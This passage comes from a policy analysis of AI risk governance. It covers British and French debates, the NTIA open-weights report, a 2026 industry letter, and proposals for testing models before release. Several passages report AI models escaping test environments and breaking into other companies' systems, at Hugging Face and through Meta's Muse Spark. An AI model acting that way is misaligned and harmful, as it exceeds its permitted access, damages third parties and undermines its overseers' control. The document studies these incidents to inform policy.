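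Two Labour peers gave him some support. Lord Griffiths, a member of the committee, said he had disagreed with its positive approach at the start. He recalled meeting Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once Germany had stopped trying to build an atomic bomb and spent decades warning about nuclear weapons. Griffiths concluded that the public needs to hear from people who have worked on a dangerous technology, such as Hinton.

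Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed with its finding that ministers had concentrated too narrowly on safety, but not with its judgement of the danger. He thought that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and that this needed a regulatory response even though it wasn't imminent.

### The replies in the Lords

When Strasburger asked what the government was doing to prevent a loss of control, Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied mostly by describing how experts disagreed. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had called fears of AI threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton had said it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. Vallance added that a central government team was monitoring AI risks, and that its long-term work had to include whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge.

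He offered more on regulation in general, saying that the government planned binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models and wanted to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The rules would focus on "systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", which was close to what the critics in both countries wanted. But he said the existing voluntary arrangement for safety tests was the correct one, although the committee had recommended mandatory tests for the riskiest models.

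Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, also asked what the government thought about the trade-off between open and closed models. He said that open models improved access and competition but might make it harder to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, while closed models might give large companies too much power. Vallance responded at length to the peers' other questions but did not address this one.

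Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the committee, denied that it had treated risk with "any lack of seriousness". She had opened the debate by calling for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure, and for policies that did not limit open-source development. But she thought the greatest danger was missing the opportunity. In closing, she said Britain should be "driven by the opportunities mitigating the risks as we go along". That is sensible advice for a risk that causes small accidents first, but Strasburger's objection was that this one might not.

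### Who should advise governments

Stowell also explained why the committee had been wary of warnings about extinction. Its members had come to see the technology industry as divided by a power struggle, and felt they had to consider where each message came from, or they might help a few companies concentrate power.

Her caution is reasonable, but it applies poorly to some of the people giving the warnings. Strasburger pointed out that Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely. Pause IA wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, and companies seeking a protected market would be unlikely to ask for that. Safety-minded laboratories have products to protect. Campaigners have different interests, since an organisation founded to pause AI would find it hard to announce that the danger had turned out to be small.

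The volunteers raised the same suspicion about the other side, saying that the French commission had major conflicts of interest, that industry representatives dominated it and that it contained no AI safety experts. Six of its 15 members worked for companies when the government appointed them: LeCun for Meta, Arthur Mensch for Mistral, Joëlle Barral for Google, and the others for Decathlon, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. A seventh, the former digital minister Cédric O, was a consultant who advised Mistral. The rest included the economist Aghion, public-sector computer scientists, a law professor and a trade unionist. Industry was heavily represented but did not have a clear majority.

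The companies also had different interests. Meta and Mistral stood to gain from support for open models, but Google's main models were closed, and Renault and Decathlon were customers for AI, not developers. LeCun and Mensch did have a conflict of interest on openness, but it is much harder to see how it would have produced the commission's views on extinction.

The lack of a safety specialist seems the more serious problem. Members can declare an interest, and their colleagues can allow for it, but a group may not notice when it is missing a whole body of research. Bouverot told parliament that the commission had heard more than 600 people and consulted about 7,000 others through an app. However, witnesses answer the questions that members think to ask, and they do not help write the conclusions.

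Britain had a milder version of the same problem. The Lords committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. Griffiths recalled that Wooldridge had urged the members at the outset to focus on the positives and not dwell on the negatives. Stowell thanked Wooldridge for his advice, and nobody in the debate suggested that he had a financial motive. But a single adviser can strongly influence the starting point of an inquiry when most of its members come from outside the field.

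The volunteers wanted the government to remove conflicts of interest from the commission. This would be difficult, because many of the people who know how to build large models work for the companies that sell or publish them. It is more practical to make members disclose their interests and to appoint people whose interests and views differ. Stowell praised the British science ministry for making its senior figures disclose their interests. To include differing views on catastrophic risk, the French commission needed at least one member who thought the risk was serious.

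### French policy afterwards

Aghion and Bouverot presented their view of AI's risks to parliament before the volunteers had written their reply. Bouverot described the risks as mainly societal and environmental. She said that people had recognised some of the dangers of social networks too late, and that France should not repeat the mistake with AI. The volunteers would have agreed that France should recognise AI's dangers early, but not that the main ones were societal and environmental.

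The commission's members kept their influence. President Macron put Bouverot in charge of preparing the February 2025 summit, and another member, Martin Tisné, led the summit's work on AI in the public interest. The first meeting in the series, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, but the French named theirs the AI Action Summit.

Parliament did not take up the volunteers' case either. In a report written before the summit, the legislators Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin blamed science fiction for excessive hopes about AI and for fears that were "not always justified". At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a speaker who had worked on the summit with Bouverot said its objective was French influence in the world. France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025), described the national AI strategy for 2023 to 2025 as an effort to spread AI through the economy.

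The government made one change in the direction the critics wanted. Shortly before the summit, it set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which coordinates the work of existing public bodies. This change is hard to attribute to the volunteers, because the commission itself had recommended that France build up its ability to evaluate AI systems.

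## The case for openness that accepts the risk is real

When Lord Kamall asked British ministers in November 2024 about the trade-off between open and closed models, they did not answer. Four months earlier, the US government had published its view that powerful open models might become dangerous, but that nobody had yet shown they were. It thought officials should leave the models unrestricted while learning to detect the danger. Much of the American technology industry now takes a similar position, though companies tend to say less about detection.

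### Watch first, restrict later if necessary

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the telecommunications agency NTIA to study open-weight models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The order covered models that could, perhaps after some modification, do things such as help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control, so NTIA had to deal with catastrophic risk from the start. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments.

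NTIA counted only marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what closed models, existing technology such as search engines, and open models already in circulation each pose. But it added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help than they could already find on the internet. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. Six months later, DeepSeek released R1, which specialised in such reasoning. That doesn't prove R1 could help anyone make a weapon, but it does mean NTIA's reassurance was soon out of date. On cyberattacks, the agency found the marginal risk unclear and guessed that better phishing might be the biggest near-term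 problem.

NTIA dealt with loss of control mostly in an endnote, where it called the risk "as-yet speculative". In 2024, agents could play Minecraft, but researchers were still trying to get them to book flights reliably. NTIA noted that other people could give an open model more permissions than its developer intended, but it thought the technology was too immature to discuss further. This part of its analysis now looks weakest, given the break-ins that models carried out in 2026.

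The agency's advice had three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should test the best closed models, because open models will probably be able to do the same things months or years later. It should also decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. For each risk they should choose warning signs, and a level at which to consider acting.
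3. **Act if the risks substantially outweigh the benefits.** The government could then require a licence before release, or let developers offer a model only through their own servers. It could also leave the model alone and control something else, such as the materials for a weapon.

The main reason for not restricting weights immediately was the lack of evidence. In the policy options chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA also warned that restrictions would make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine, slow safety research and perhaps drive talent and investment abroad. The danger would remain if other countries kept publishing theirs. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

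In *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024), Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, said that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier, and that the agency's report took "a more balanced view" that recognised the benefits of openness.

NTIA identified the biggest weakness in its own advice. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. The agency also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them, so its case for waiting depended on somebody building that capacity. A government that leaves open models alone without building it is following only the easier part of the advice.

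### Who signed the July 2026 letter

The open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" is the fullest recent statement of the position. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first signatories on Friday 24 July, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). The August list of signatories on Microsoft's website includes all six and Amazon, but not Anthropic. It also includes companies such as Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens and Uber, which are mainly customers for AI and want it to be cheap.

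A company's signature on the letter is weak evidence that it will publish open models. On 25 July, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributed OpenAI's absence to its coming stock-market listing, which depended on income from closed models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported the same day that OpenAI had signed, though its business model had not changed. Signing also required little of the company, because the letter asks the government to act and does not commit any company to publishing a model.

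### What the signatories argue

The signatories' first argument is about access. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one from scratch or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signatories would keep frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised models everywhere else. This is a good argument for open models in general, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models. If most of the economy can run on cheaper models, it loses less when a developer withholds a dangerous one.

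Supporters also argue that open weights increase competition among developers and among companies that sell cloud services, chips and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. NTIA, however, expected open weights to help smaller companies that build applications but not to change much at the frontier, where training a model takes enormous amounts of computing power. Kimi K3's results suggest that NTIA underestimated how close an open model could come to the best models. NTIA also warned that a large company might publish a model to make its own technology the standard, and then benefit from other people's unpaid improvements.

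Open weights also give customers control. A company that runs a model itself can keep its data private, adapt the model to its work and avoid depending on one supplier. The best example is the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Constantin thought that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf at the time.

The signatories admit that released weights cannot be recalled and carry "real and distinct risks". They still conclude that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders' need for capable models also doesn't by itself justify open release, since a developer could give a closed model to selected defenders. The usual answer is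 that selection misses small organisations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes this point in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* and cites Hugging Face's use of open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident.

The signatories also argue that intruders can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that if the whole economy relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. This is true, and Fable 5 is again a good example. But openness doesn't guarantee variety. NTIA pointed out that if enough companies build on the same open model, they will all share its flaws.

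Finally, the letter compares AI with open-source software, which many programmers can inspect and repair. It argues that a broad community of researchers could likewise examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop better safeguards. The comparison works for accidents, because a hospital that finds a flaw in its open model will want to install the repair. But a person who wants help with an attack will remove the safeguard, however good it is. NTIA drew a similar distinction when it found that flaws are easier to prevent if whoever runs the model doesn't want them.

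The signatories ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found this position the only surprising part of the letter.

### Power in a few hands

Most of the catastrophes in this dispute involve an attack or an AI that escapes human control. Some supporters of openness are more afraid that a small group will control very powerful AI and use it to dominate everyone else. That could also be an existential catastrophe, because most people would permanently lose their say over the future. On this view, closed control is itself a danger, and rules that keep the best models closed might increase it.

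Zuckerberg makes this argument at length in an essay covered by Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He argues, roughly, that people want different things and disagree about how to live, so no single superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) could be good to all of them. It would have to put some people's values first. But people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, so that nobody has enough of an advantage to rule the rest.

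He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems.

The first half of each example is convincing, because people have good reasons to fear unchecked power without any new theory of AI. The second half depends on whether the defender can counter the attacker with the same means. A lawyer can answer another lawyer in court, but having a brilliant AI assistant doesn't stop a person from catching an engineered virus.

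Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He says that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, and he expects defenders to have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models. Somebody would then have to keep those models from everyone else and decide who counts as a defender. He also wants AI companies to give the government early copies of new models during training, so that engineers can repair critical systems in time. Both ideas are sensible, but they would give the state a head start, and he lists government tyranny among the dangers to avoid.

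The argument also assumes that people control the AI systems they own. Chan and Ortutay noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. If powerful systems sometimes act against their owners' wishes, giving one to everybody will not produce a balance of power among people.

Wide access is different from open weights. Much of what Zuckerberg promises is a service: a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people, and an auction in which paying users bid for computing time. The company that runs the service keeps control of the model. Publishing the weights removes that control, but whoever owns the most computers can still run more copies and train the next model. NTIA worried that open weights might make the industry look more competitive than it was while a few companies kept most of the computing power and skilled staff. So open weights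 reduce the concentration of power, but perhaps by less than their supporters hope.

### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. A researcher who uses a closed model through its developer's service sees the answers but not the calculations behind them. With the weights, researchers can trace those calculations, work known as interpretability. They can also retrain the model to test whether its safeguards survive, and others can repeat the experiment on an identical copy.

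Several groups told NTIA that open weights can help safety research. The academic Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called weights "essential for several forms of scientific research", including work on safety and security. EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, said that open weights let many people outside the few industry laboratories study safety. RAND, which had no open model to promote, agreed that publishing weights can help safety research.

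NTIA's example was Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that outside researchers used to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI had introduced the underlying method but kept its models closed. NTIA also considered weights necessary for most useful outside testing, though a thorough audit also requires the training data and code.

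This is probably the strongest argument for openness to people who fear catastrophe, because it concerns the problem they want to solve. But NTIA warned that experiments on open models can reveal new ways to attack closed ones, which often share the same weaknesses. It also described a compromise, in which a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers but not the public. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, this would keep much of the benefit. However, it would exclude some of the students and independent researchers who make open research valuable, and the developer might be tempted to leave out its harshest critics.

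### When supporters would accept a restriction

People who accept that the risk is real but oppose restrictions now should tell their critics what would change their minds. Otherwise, their policy would be the same as that of people who think the risk is imaginary.

The signatories of the July letter don't give a threshold for restrictions. They object to "premature" restrictions, which implies that a restriction could be appropriate later, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a dangerous result in a laboratory test counts as a demonstration, they could accept a rule that stops a release. If only an actual attack counts, the rule would come too late to stop the release of the model that caused it. More than 270 organisations would struggle to agree on a threshold, but they could have said that there should be one.

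NTIA came closest, with a grid in an appendix to its report that covers one risk, that a model helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. The grid's two axes are how much training the attacker would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If a model could guide someone with a master's degree, and the materials came from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If an average adult could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option in the grid is to restrict the models. If the attacker would need a doctorate and the same heavily regulated materials, the recommendation is to do nothing.

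NTIA called this an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. It had good reason not to set a simple size limit. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dangerous model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. A threshold based on what a model enables people to do should last longer, but applying it requires testing models.

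Zuckerberg still supports openness but has moved towards accepting conditions on it. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model because of safety concerns, then promised to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. This is a real concession because it implies that some models could fail, but the criteria would apply only to Meta.

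Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological and chemical weapons because history offers few clues about how likely an attack is. He observes that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He also discusses what should happen if harmful examples begin to appear. Lord Strasburger's objection to managing risks as they arise applies here too, because the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

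## The case for testing every capable model before release

The safety criteria that Zuckerberg has promised would apply only to Meta. Other people want a rule for every developer. They think governments should test any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its developer releases it, rather than ban open models or exempt them.

### Amodei's two dangers

Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this view in a statement he published for Anthropic on 27 July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that a ban would not help with either of the dangers that worried him.

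Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China's government the most capable threat, but not the only one. This danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

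His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not apply to them.

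Amodei proposed three measures instead. Two, keeping advanced chips from China and stopping industrial-scale distillation, mainly address the first danger. The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He wanted the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

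He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access and customers' control, but not with its optimism about defence. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thought defending against such a weapon would take years even if the response went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. He offered this as a possibility for testers to check.

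Amodei had been more specific about enforcement in an essay the month before. According to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*, he proposed a system like American aviation regulation, with compulsory outside audits of the largest models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model failed, its release should be "blocked or reversed". Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, so for these models the system depends on testing before release.

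Amodei called pre-release testing "close to a consensus", and he has some support. The Anthropic co-founder Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American standards body that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and the arrangement could become law once the tests had proved effective. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way calls for mandatory review from the start.

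But people who agree on testing may disagree about what should happen when a test goes badly or takes too long. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weakness in one proposed American framework. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. A missed deadline might therefore allow the release of a dangerous open model, which could not be recalled.

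### Would testing favour the closed labs?

Amodei's critics suspect that compulsory testing would protect companies like his. Techdirt (2026) accepted that safety testing matters, but warned that a legal requirement could turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could manage. It also asked why Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation, since tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it. That is a good objection if the aim is to prevent attacks, but it doesn't address Amodei's first fear, which is about a rival state whose progress he also wants to slow.

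In August 2026 Amodei defended his approach to regulation in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, with exemptions based on revenue, training spending or a model's abilities. In the argument that followed, David Sacks said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, took Amodei's side on regulation. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

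The exemption addresses most of the worry about small companies. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, although distillation may weaken that assumption by making capable models cheaper. But even a free and fair test would hurt open developers more, because they may have to withhold a dangerous model that a closed competitor could sell after adding safeguards. That result is sensible if open release is riskier, but it still benefits Anthropic.

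Anthropic has a lot of business to protect. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. It overtook OpenAI in business customers in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and one technology executive called the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their advantage.

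Some evidence points the other way. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, and that OpenAI later endorsed a weaker version without the tests. Anthropic would have to pay for those tests too. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's stock-market filing warns investors that tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. A company might accept such rules if they hurt its rivals more, but the rivals that worry Anthropic most are largely outside the reach of American law.

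*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the most useful suggestion. It concludes that a threshold based on capability, with smaller developers exempt, is the right structure, but that AI labs should not set the threshold alone. A government can adopt Amodei's idea without involving him in setting the threshold.

### How tiered release would work

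Amodei did not say in July how a government should decide whether an open model had passed. Two documents go much further. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), is a joint work of Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models.

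At present, each developer decides for itself whether to test a model before release. In 2025 OpenAI tested hostile versions of its gpt-oss model before publishing it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of that release without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders could not check whether the two companies had judged the risk correctly.

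Under the scheme that Tse and colleagues describe, a release would go roughly like this:

1. The developer compares the model with the best closed ones. If it is more capable than they are, it gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit. If it is about equal, it gets standard tests, and if it is well behind, a simpler check is enough.
2. Testers measure the worst case. They attack the model as a well-resourced criminal would, by fine-tuning away its refusals or editing its weights, and then see what it can do. They also estimate the marginal risk.
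3. The developer considers who could use the model, where they might run it, and how much harm society could absorb. For example, a given ability in biology is less dangerous if companies that sell DNA check what their customers order.
4. The developer puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green model. It should restrict a yellow one, perhaps by giving it to vetted researchers or offering it only through its own servers. It should suspend the release of a red one until a new evaluation.
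5. If the developer later changes the training data, the methods, the tools the model can use or the form of release, it tests the affected parts again.

In the second step, the testers remove the model's safeguards and then measure what it can do for someone determined to misuse it, so refusals by the original version matter little. This addresses the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards.

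Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because a closed developer's controls reduce some of the risk. Treating open and closed models alike therefore means testing both, but not necessarily setting the same pass mark. Amodei does not address this difference in his statement, though it could decide whether many frontier models get published.

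Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In August 2026 the company gave vetted security partners access, then offered the model more widely through its servers. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has proposed similar stages, according to SmarterX. These cases show that an open developer can delay publication and still publish. They are weaker evidence that a developer would cancel a release after a bad result, and Z.AI was assessing its own product.

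The framework's main weakness is that the developer decides which zone a model belongs in. Özcan and colleagues would give more of this work to government AI safety institutes, which would set the thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. If a model crosses a threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only verified researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

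Even a good institute could not prove a model safe. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and adds an example from Anthropic. After extensive tests that month, the company could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

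A testing law has to say what happens when the result is unclear. Very few frontier models may qualify for open release if the developer must show that a model is safe, but some dangerous ones will get through if the government must show that it is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer and would allow open release only when there is credible evidence that a model's risks are manageable. Amodei left the question open. Unless it is settled, two governments could both adopt "mandatory testing" and end up with opposite policies.

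Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and had turned down some of their refusals. Mishcon de Reya noted that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented this, so the law would also need to cover how companies run their tests.

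### Bans, subsidies and a bargain

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would make testing a legal requirement. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that any reason for supervising closed models also applies to open ones, and that the White House was wrong to leave open models out of its review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less when more people will be able to copy it.

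He would ban any model that fails. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face would have to remove it, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could not run it. He also wants every developer that sells in the American market, including Chinese developers, to follow the same safety rules.

Simon Hedlin worries more about what people would use if American developers stopped releasing open models. Most capable open models are Chinese, so the rest of the world would depend on whatever safeguards Chinese companies choose. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin also wants some federal agencies to prefer secure American open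 models when they buy AI, and he wants closed labs to sell open developers the right to train on the closed models' outputs.

The money would give open developers a reason to invest in safety, which they otherwise have to fund while giving their product away. But someone would still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to earn the payment, so Hedlin's plan depends on the same tests as Amodei's. It also wouldn't influence a developer that doesn't want the money.

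The closed labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including distillation. They might need it because competitors that share information or agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is to prevent a disaster (Felstead 2025). *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that labs that accept this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

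This would help developers who build on open models plan ahead, and closed labs would have to give up something in return for their privileges. But an evaluator who finds a problem shortly before a promised release date will be under pressure to let the model through, so the law should make clear that a missed date is acceptable. A lab could also avoid the obligation by declining the antitrust protection, and Chinese developers would have no reason to join.

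### Weights that nobody should publish

Some people go further and argue that weights above a certain level of capability should stay private. Özcan and colleagues take this view of models in the top tier of their system, writing that if a model cannot be released safely, "it must not be released at all". They think models may eventually become too capable for any form of openness to be safe. Most of the world would then have no access to them, and they accept that this may be the safest course. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued similarly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers should not open-source models whose extreme risks outweigh the benefits, at least not at first.

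Nobody can recall published weights or prove that a frontier model is safe, and most people in the dispute accept both facts. If a mistake could kill millions of people, it therefore seems reasonable to withhold a model even when tests have found nothing clearly wrong. Researchers would lose some access, but they could recover part of it through sandboxes and vetted downloads.

The strict view has serious drawbacks. It would leave the most capable AI with a few companies and governments, which is the catastrophe Zuckerberg fears most. Someone would also have to decide which models to restrict, and deciding by ability would require the same imperfect tests. The strict view also faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. But they also class a restriction on open release as a prior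 restraint, a limit on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

The strict view and the testing view may have similar results in practice. If a government tests every capable model, puts the burden of proof on developers and uses a lower threshold for open models, it will probably keep the most capable weights private without passing a ban.

### One untested release

All these proposals have the same weak point. If one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model without a test, people everywhere can download it. Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Sacks expects China will not accept the same constraints.

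MacCarthy has the most detailed answer. He compares his ban with gun control, which he says has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns. Most people find models on a few large websites and run them on rented computers, and American law can reach many of those businesses. This argument is more convincing for very large models such as Kimi K3, because few people could run them at home and a cloud company might notice a banned model on its machines.

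The argument for banning dangerous open-weight models is less convincing when applied to a determined group. Unlike a gun, a model file can be copied, so one person can give it to thousands. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and repost it for ordinary users. Hosting sites and cloud companies outside the United States could also keep it available. A ban would probably reduce the number of people with a dangerous model, which would help against fraud or routine hacking. It would help much less against a pandemic, because a single successful group would be enough to cause one.

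MacCarthy recognises the problem of foreign companies and proposes using access to the American market as leverage in talks with China. Hedlin thinks those talks would go better if the United States had frontier open models of its own, because both governments would then accept similar limits. Otherwise, China might see an American safety proposal as an excuse to hold back China's industry. Hedlin also wants the United States to share methods for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

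The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is modest evidence that pre-release testing could work. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, has endorsed the idea that some models should not be published, and it delayed releasing one model's weights while it ran tests. But the framework is voluntary, and it excludes loss of control because the two organisations found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Amodei's tests would include it, so even two sides that favour testing would have to agree on what to test for.

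Even without China, if a closed American model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, testers could warn the government before an open model catches up. Mishcon de Reya argues that keeping weights closed only gains time, and that people should build computer systems that stay secure when attackers have capable AI. That is good advice for software, which engineers can repair quickly. To protect against a pandemic, governments would have to use the time to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines, starting before they knew how much time they had.

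## How close open models come to the best closed ones in cyberattack

When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments and companies have until an open model catches up to prepare for it. This interval is the capability lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Researchers have measured it most closely for cyberattack, partly because the model either breaks in or fails, which makes hacking tests easy to mark.

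While open models lag behind the best closed ones, security teams with access to the closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them.

### How testers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to give an open model and leading closed models the same tasks, find a closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this.

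CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, using a method from educational testing. Item response theory looks at which students got which questions right, and estimates from this how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

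where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

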